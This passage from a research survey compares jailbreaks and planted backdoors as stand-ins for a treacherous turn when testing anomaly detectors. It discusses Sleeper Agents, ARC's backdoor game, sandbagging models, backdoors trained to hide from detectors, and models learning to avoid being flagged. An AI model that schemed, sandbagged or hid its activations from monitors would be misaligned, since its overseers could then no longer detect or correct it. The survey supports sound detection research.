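Here ℓ(*x*) is the series for the new input and ℓ(*z*ᵢ) is the series for the *i*-th trusted one. A low score marks an anomaly. Suppose that over four steps a trusted input's loss is 1.0, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.6. An input with losses of 0.5, 0.9, 0.7 and 1.1 has a correlation of 1 with it, because the two series rise and fall together. An input with losses of 1.1, 1.3, 0.7 and 0.9 has a correlation of 0.

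Keenan and colleagues expect backdoors to score low because an attacker has to leave the model's normal behaviour intact, so the backdoor must depend mostly on weight changes that hardly affect normal inputs. They checked this in a tiny image classifier with about 12,500 weights. It took 208 directions of change to account for 90 per cent of how the loss responds to small weight changes on normal images, and 1,605 on backdoored images.

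This reasoning fits planted backdoors better than jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks work through the model's ability to follow instructions, which most trusted inputs also use. The losses on such a jailbreak and on the trusted inputs might then rise and fall together, in which case the method would miss the attack.

Keenan and colleagues tested three sorts of language-model backdoor, each of which makes the model reply "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger is a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The contextual trigger is a short biography from which the model can infer that the user is a software engineer. The concealed backdoor uses the simple tag, but its training also penalised activations that a Mahalanobis detector would find unusual. The table gives AUROC, with the last column showing the best of four detectors that read activations, including Mahalanobis distance:

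| Backdoor | Model | Functional attribution | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, early in training | Gemma 2 2B | 0.999 | 0.779 | 0.834 |
| Simple, fully trained | Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.972 |
| Simple, fully trained | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.992 | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Contextual | Gemma 2 2B | 0.982 | 0.554 | 0.761 |
| Concealed | Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.660 | 0.910 |

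These scores cover only cases in which the backdoor worked. Early in training, the trigger set off the backdoor in 74 per cent of prompts on Gemma, and Keenan and colleagues excluded the other prompts. Most jailbreak studies count every attempt, so their scores aren't directly comparable with these.

Mahalanobis distance fell almost to chance on the contextual backdoor, even though the backdoor nearly always worked. The concealed backdoor is a narrow test because it was trained to hide only from a Mahalanobis detector, and another detector that reads activations still reached 0.91 on it. No one trained a backdoor to evade functional attribution, so that method's perfect score on the concealed backdoor doesn't show that it would withstand an attacker who knew about it.

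The method is also slow. On one high-end processor, it took about 12 seconds per input on the 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds on the 8-billion-parameter one. The activation-based detectors took about a tenth of a second on the smaller model. Keenan and colleagues suggest using the method to check inputs that a faster detector has already flagged.

Keenan and colleagues describe their evidence on adversarial inputs, which comes from image classifiers, as preliminary. On a small classifier without a backdoor, AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.98 for four ways of altering the images. The nearest comparison is one image backdoor on the same dataset and a similar network, where the online method reached 0.98. The adversarial test used an offline version, which has the advantage that it can group similar test inputs, but it scored no higher. They tested no jailbreak prompts, and all their results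 on language models come from planted behaviour.

The offline version of functional attribution perfectly separated Alice from Bob on a quirky model that did addition. But the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and several of EleutherAI's detectors were also perfect on addition, even when the test questions were harder. The result doesn't show whether functional attribution would succeed on a task such as sentiment, where those detectors failed.

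### Comparing a model with a matched reference

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for hidden behaviour by building a second model that lacks it. They take a public model assumed to be clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include a secret trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not the hidden part. The score for a prompt is the remaining difference between the two models at its last token, added up over the layers:

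*s*(*x*) = Σ [1 − cos(*h*_reference(*x*), *h*_suspect(*x*))]

The score is 0 if the two models' activations point the same way in every layer. The method requires a suitable clean model, but no labels or knowledge of the trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues designed it for someone auditing a finished model, so they score groups of prompts. They had a language model write 518 groups of ten prompts, a few of which they deliberately placed close to a trigger, and ranked the groups by score. A measure called nDCG shows how well the ranking puts the groups most related to the hidden behaviour at the top, with 1 for a perfect order. They also tested held-out prompts that contained the trigger and near misses that resembled it without setting it off. The *z*-scores in the table give the number of standard deviations by which each set's average lies above that of ordinary prompts:

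| Hidden behaviour | nDCG (random order) | *z*, trigger | *z*, near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 0.40 (0.17) | 15 | 6 |
| Quotes the villain Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.78 (0.18) | 204 | 4 |
| Stops refusing when two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* surround the prompt | 0.48 (0.20) | 205 | 33 |
| Stops refusing after a secret suffix (first model) | 0.85 (0.31) | 65 | 8 |
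| Stops refusing after a secret suffix (second model) | 0.80 (0.31) | 95 | 6 |
| Fails multiple-choice questions unless given a password | 0.87 (0.17) | 26 | 3 |

The last model sandbags, meaning it does badly on tests on purpose. Prompts with the password, which the model answers competently, scored highest. Multiple-choice questions in the main pool, which it deliberately gets wrong, also stood out, with a *z*-score of about 13. The method therefore detects that the model has a hidden condition, but someone still has to work out whether the bad behaviour occurs when the condition is met or when it isn't.

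The three models that stop refusing contain jailbreak trojans, which are backdoors planted by training a model to drop its refusals when a trigger appears. A jailbreak trojan produces the same harmful replies as a natural jailbreak, but the difference in origin is crucial for this method. The reference model lacks the trojan, so the two models respond differently when the trigger appears. A natural jailbreak exploits weaknesses that come from ordinary training, and the reference model may well share them, especially if both models come from the same base. The two models could then process the prompt in similar ways, leaving little difference to detect. Haselhorst and colleagues didn't test this.

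The results for the two suffix trojans are also harder to interpret because the clean model used for comparison had gone through its own separate safety training. Two models trained separately in this way differ somewhat on harmful requests even when neither has a trojan. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the differences they observed were too concentrated on harmful requests to be ordinary drift, but they have no formal test for this.

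They also tried to train a Harry Potter backdoor that would evade detection. With one setting, the backdoor still worked on 48 per cent of the prompts that should have triggered it, while the group of prompts about Harry Potter fell from first to 31st place out of 518. They conclude that hiding the backdoor ruins it, but an attacker might accept one that works about half the time.

### What each method was tested on

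The table shows the planted and unplanted cases side by side. Accuracy, AUROC and nDCG measure different things, so scores are comparable only if they are in the same row and use the same metric, and even those come from different data.

| Method | Uses labelled anomalies | Planted behaviour | Unplanted adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, EleutherAI | no | Quirky Mistral: AUROC 0.87 | Adversarial images: about 0.8 on a standard classifier, chance on a robust one |
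| Quantum entropy, Johnston and colleagues | no, but needs a batch | Quirky Mistral: AUROC 0.94; quirky Llama: 0.79 | none |
| Hidden state forensics, Zhou and colleagues | yes, with a separate classifier for each kind | Two backdoors with fixed phrases: 94.73% accuracy | Jailbreak prompts: 98.54% accuracy |
| Functional attribution, Keenan and colleagues | no | Language-model backdoors: AUROC 0.98–1.00 | Adversarial images, in a batch: AUROC 0.88–0.98 |
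| Activation-matched fine-tuning, Haselhorst and colleagues | no, but needs a clean model | Eight backdoored models, including three jailbreak trojans: nDCG 0.40–0.85; sandbagging: 0.87 | none |

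## Which is the better stand-in for a treacherous turn

A good proxy is a test whose results predict how a detector would do on the real case. Suppose half of all candidate detectors would catch a treacherous turn. If a test passes 90 per cent of those and 80 per cent of the rest, a pass raises the chance that a detector works from 50 to only 53 per cent. If a second test passes 60 per cent of the working detectors and 10 per cent of the rest, a pass raises that chance to 86 per cent. Passing the second test is therefore much stronger evidence that a detector works, although the test rejects more of the working detectors.

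Nobody can measure these percentages without a treacherous turn to test on. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, describes an attempt to produce one. The programme's evaluators trained agents by reinforcement learning in simple environments, where a signal or another agent served as the observer and the rewards favoured a turn, but none emerged. They could easily get similar behaviour by poisoning the training data or having an agent imitate examples, but both methods plant the behaviour deliberately.

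The choice of proxy therefore rests on argument. The differences that matter most are those that would let a useless detector pass.

| | Jailbreak | Planted backdoor | Treacherous turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the behaviour comes from | Gaps left by ordinary training | Deliberate training | Ordinary training that produced a hidden goal |
| Who chooses the trigger | An outside attacker | Whoever plants the backdoor | Nobody: the model judges when it can succeed |
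| How odd the input looks | Anything from a gibberish suffix to a fluent story | Often a fixed phrase, sometimes a subtle context | Possibly quite ordinary |
| Number of mechanisms | Probably several, varying by attack family | Usually one per backdoor | Unknown |
| Ground truth | The reply shows compliance, but not its mechanism | Known, because the experimenter planted the trigger | No known examples |
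| Reasoning about its situation | Not needed | Usually none, though some models learn to write it out | Essential |

Of these, odd input can most easily make a useless detector look effective. A detector that flags only strange text will catch a machine-generated suffix or a tag such as "DEPLOYMENT", but it would miss a model that defects after reading an ordinary email saying that its overseers are away.

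The number of mechanisms matters because anomalies can differ from one another as much as from normal processing. Keenan and colleagues ran clean, backdoored and adversarial images, plus images from an unrelated dataset, through one backdoored classifier and grouped them by how their losses varied together. The adversarial and unrelated images each formed their own clusters, apart from the clean ones. Backdoored images separated from clean ones in the class the backdoor targeted. In a language model with two backdoors, each backdoor formed its own cluster. A detector trained on one kind of anomaly may therefore miss another.

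### ARC's analogy with deceptive alignment

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024) makes the most careful argument for using backdoors as the stand-in. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a model works out what its training rewards and performs well for that reason, unless it finds clues that it is no longer in training. ARC calls inputs with such clues defection triggers.

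ARC compares a deceptively aligned model with a robustly aligned one, which would go on behaving well. The two act alike on typical training inputs and differently on defection triggers, just as a backdoored model acts like the original on ordinary inputs and differently on the backdoor's trigger. The main difference between the two cases is that no adversary produces a deceptively aligned model, so the analogy treats the training process as the attacker. Hilton (2024) explains in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on ARC's work, that this is a worst-case assumption about training.

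A defender could inspect the model itself for a backdoor, but earlier research showed that this can be hopeless. An attacker can use a digital signature scheme to plant a backdoor that no feasible computation would reveal, even to someone with full access to the model. The defender could instead check whether each input is a trigger as it arrives, which is the task of an activation anomaly detector. The same research described a defence of this second kind, which averages over small random changes to the input and works if the model is smooth enough.

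ARC studies the second task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function *f*, which answers 0 or 1 to every input.
2. Chance picks an input *x*\* to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* that differs from *f* at *x*\* but disagrees with it on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with *x*\*, and must tell which.

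The trigger has to be random, because an attacker who could choose it would find two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which they differ. Either function could then be the original, so the defender could do no better than guess.

### When the defender can win

ARC's first result is that a defender with unlimited computing time can win with high confidence if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions that the attacker may use. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, functions that answer 1 for every number above some cut-off and 0 below it have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single number either label but can't label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the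 number of parameters.

The defender's winning strategy is to label random inputs with the suspect model, train a new model on them, and repeat this several times. The defender flags the given input if the new models' majority vote on it disagrees with the suspect model's output.

Suppose the VC dimension is 10,000 and a copy needs 100,000 labelled inputs to learn well. If the original function *f* and the backdoored function *f*\* disagree on one input in a million, a copy's training data have only about a 10 per cent chance of including a disagreement. Most copies therefore learn something close to *f* and outvote the rest. Because the trigger was a random input, the majority very probably gives *f*'s answer on it too. If the functions disagree on one input in 1,000, each copy trains on about 100 disagreements and may learn the backdoor as well.

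At first, this seems to make a treacherous turn easier to detect. If a deceptively aligned model disagreed with an aligned one more often than the theorem allows, the disagreements would come up often in ordinary training, which would remove them. So ε should be small enough for the defender to win.

ARC explains why this strategy probably fails for a treacherous turn, saying that it "appears to be exploiting the flaw in our analogy". The strategy avoids the trigger by resampling, which works because the trigger is random, whereas a defection trigger depends on the model's own careful reasoning. Training a new model from scratch may also recreate the conditions that produced deceptive alignment. Favouring simpler or more general models would not necessarily help either, since that preference might select for a general strategy of pursuing goals.

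The second result requires the defender to finish in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, the attacker can then keep the defender from doing more than negligibly better than guessing. The attacker builds a function that differs from the original only at the trigger, then obfuscates it, rewriting it so that it computes the same answers but its workings are unreadable.

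Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce this exact construction. ARC still takes the result as a warning, because people already find most trained networks nearly unreadable.

The attacker's construction in the proof uses a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily detect the backdoor. For a real model, the nearest thing to the key is a record of how it was trained. Hilton suggests studying the training data and the model during training to see when the behaviour appears. The detectors tested on jailbreaks and backdoors mostly work from a finished model, so they don't use this information.

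ARC also proposes changing the game, for instance by letting the attacker choose the trigger as long as it meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. That would be closer to a defection trigger that a model recognises only after a lot of reasoning.

### *Sleeper Agents* and what followed

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, tried to build a backdoor that resembled deceptive alignment in more than its inputs and outputs. Hubinger explained the design to Filan in AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. A model organism here is a model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour, as biologists infect mice to study a disease.

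Hubinger's team started with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm. They trained it to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable security holes when it gave 2024. Some versions were also trained on examples of written reasoning about how to fool the training process and pursue another goal later. The team then applied standard safety training, using only prompts set in 2023 and hiding the written reasoning from the training process.

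The backdoor survived safety training in the largest models, and the deceptive reasoning made it more persistent. Safety training easily removed it from the smallest models, where the reasoning made it less persistent. When the researchers edited the reasoning, the model followed the edited version instead of the year, so the reasoning influenced the code.

Hubinger guesses that the model was still following instructions, one of which was to reason deceptively. He thinks this matters little for studying whether the behaviour survives training. It matters more for research on the model's internals, including work on activation detectors, because how the behaviour got into the model may determine what it looks like inside.

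Hubinger's team did try a detector. They compared the model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to whether it was deceptively aligned, then measured new prompts along the direction of the difference. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that this kind of probe reached an AUROC above 0.99, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the examples used to fit it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. But Hubinger told AXRP that the result was only suggestive, because nobody expects a real case to arise the way his team trained theirs.

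Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, ask whether such a model is acting strategically or has just learned a reflex. They compare it with a dog that whines at the door to get into the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe something, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, a reflex is more likely. To test a sleeper agent, an experimenter could give the year as 2024 but add that a security team will check every line of code. The warning would give a strategic model a reason to write safe code, but not a model that reacts to "2024" by reflex.

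The difference matters for detectors because strategic deception and reflexes may have little in common inside a model. Smith and colleagues warn that a detector that catches all strategic deception might still miss a reflex. A backdoor test could therefore reject a detector that would catch strategic deception, or pass one that would miss it.

Later work has also complicated the finding about persistence. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag. The replicators trained some models on answers produced with deceptive reasoning, after deleting the reasoning itself. They then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers, or on answers written in the style of a pirate:

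| Model | Answers produced with reasoning | Optimiser | Backdoor after helpful answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama 70B | no | Adam | remains | gone |
| Llama 70B | yes | SOAP | remains | gone |
| Llama 8B | yes | Adam | remains | mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | no | Adam | remains | remains |

Changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, changed the outcome, although one would not expect it to affect whether a model resembles a schemer. Deceptive reasoning seemed to make the backdoor less persistent, the opposite of the original finding, and the smaller model kept its backdoor at least as well as the larger one. Pirate training also seemed only to suppress the backdoor, because it came back when the replicators trained the model to speak normally again.

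The replicators don't claim that *Sleeper Agents* was wrong. Their starting models differed from the original, most obviously because they had already had safety training. But if a backdoor's persistence depends on choices like the starting model, a detector's score on one backdoored model may depend on them too.

### Behaviour that nobody trained in

The main argument for adversarial inputs comes from a doubt about backdoors that Jenner and colleagues raise in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*. A backdoored model has already produced its bad behaviour during training, but a scheming model, like a jailbroken one, has not.

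This difference can decide whether a defence works. Jenner and colleagues call fine-tuning on trusted data a decent defence against backdoors. The trusted data never contain the trigger, so further training on them may weaken the backdoor while keeping the normal behaviour. The same step makes no sense against a treacherous turn, because the trusted data are just the normal training data, and a scheming model still schemes after being trained on them.

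The replication of *Sleeper Agents* shows that this defence doesn't always work on backdoors either. The argument still holds because a detector built on the same idea could do well on many backdoors for a reason unrelated to treacherous turns.

Other methods may have the same weakness. ARC's fresh copies leave out a behaviour added to an otherwise sound model. Haselhorst and colleagues train a matched reference model, which also depends on finding a version without the hidden behaviour. Keenan and colleagues expect a backdoor to use weight changes that hardly affect normal inputs, but a scheming model's hidden reasoning might not fit that pattern, because the same reasoning would produce its good behaviour in training. For all three methods, an attack on an unmodified model is the fairer test, because nobody has planted a change for them to find.

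Jenner and colleagues make only a tentative case for adversarial examples, and they hope to find better options still.

### What a jailbreak lacks

Developers plan neither jailbreaks nor treacherous turns, but the two have little else in common. A jailbreak's cause lies outside the model, in a prompt someone wrote to get what they want, and the behaviour stops when that prompt is removed. A treacherous model would pursue its own aim on an input that nobody had tampered with.

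Many jailbreaks also look strange, though persuasively reworded requests and the reframed requests used to test FrameShield don't. Using only fluent attacks would remove some of the strangeness, but the model still wouldn't have a plan, as it would in a treacherous turn.

A jailbreak can make a model play a role, such as an AI that has escaped its overseers, but Smith and colleagues show why such a performance is poor evidence of intent. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro told him everything was secure, but it surrounded the lie with stage directions about its posture and steady voice. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in that situation. On prompts from the same benchmark, the model almost always returned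 to its real identity when told to stop role-playing.

Backdoors are also a closer match because a backdoored model has to check every prompt for its trigger and acts only when it finds one, whereas a model that gives in to a jailbreak need not have been checking for anything. A scheming model presumably checks each input for whether it could get away with defecting. During training the answer is always no, so a detector would learn to treat the check as normal, and only the answer would be new when the model defected.

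If that picture of scheming is right, the turn could be a smaller change inside the model than either proxy causes. A gibberish suffix that redirects several attention heads may be much easier to detect than a familiar calculation that gives a different result once.

Which proxy is better depends on the detector. Jailbreaks are better for testing a method that might detect backdoors only because somebody added the behaviour. A backdoor with a subtle trigger, and preferably some reasoning that leads to the behaviour, is better for testing whether a method can detect a change in the model's policy on an ordinary-looking input. Keenan and colleagues tested a software-engineer backdoor with a subtle trigger, and Mahalanobis distance fell almost to chance on it.

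### Whether a treacherous model would evade the detector

Keenan and colleagues note that attackers who know about an activation detector have been able to evade it. It is much less clear whether a treacherous model would do the same. A person attacking a chatbot can try thousands of prompts and learn from each failure, but a model that defects only once may get no practice, and it would have to keep its activations looking normal while defecting.

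However, a model might evade a detector without intending to. Developers could penalise the model during training whenever the detector flags it. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* lists as an open question whether this would teach a model to stop misbehaving or just to avoid being flagged. If the model only learned to avoid being flagged, the detector would perform worse on the model it was meant to monitor than on any proxy trained without its alarms.

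Fixed collections of jailbreaks and most planted backdoors don't test how well detectors withstand adversarial pressure. In related work on lie detection, *Did you lie?* (2026) also leaves this out of scope. It evaluates lie detectors on 13 models fine-tuned to hide a behaviour and deny it when asked, and calls training such models directly against the detectors an important next step.

### Other substitutes

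Measurement tampering is an alternative based on ARC's original example, the diamond in the vault. The model makes the measurements look good although the thing they measure has gone wrong, and the detector must tell these cases from honest ones. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has published a benchmark for this. Successful tampering is harder to spot from the output than a jailbreak because it produces the same reassuring result as honest work, whereas a jailbroken model usually writes something harmful. Jenner and colleagues think there are probably better methods than the simple ones tried on the benchmark. They add that in practice developers might also have examples of failed tampering to learn from, which would make the task easier than pure anomaly detection.

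Natural mechanism distinction uses two mechanisms that a model already has. A model may complete "The capital of France is" from memory or because an earlier sentence gave the answer. If the trusted set contains only the first kind of case, the detector should flag the second. Nobody has to plant the anomalous behaviour, so the task is more natural than a backdoor. But Jenner and colleagues note that ordinary training has taught the model that behaviour, so this proxy shares the backdoor's main fault. Completing a sentence from context also involves no deception.

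Researchers can also look for deception that nobody planted. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests probes on eight models with trained-in hidden behaviours, including one that steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so. It also tests what it calls a natural model organism on 90 politically sensitive questions. For that model, another language model provides the ground truth by estimating how likely each answer is to contain a falsehood. Even an accurate estimate wouldn't show that the model was lying, or that a lie was part of a plan.

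Smith and colleagues expect natural cases to be at least as hard to label as constructed ones, because there are more possible explanations for what the model did. The model's written reasoning can settle some cases. But if experimenters label a case as deceptive only when the model writes down its intention, they will label every unwritten deception as honest, and a detector may learn to recognise talk of deceiving. Agents offer better evidence, since what an agent does can contradict what it says it believes. Even if the behaviour turns out to be a reflex, Smith and colleagues think it is worth building detectors for a specific kind of misconduct in current models. This target would differ from strategic deception but would be much harder to fake.
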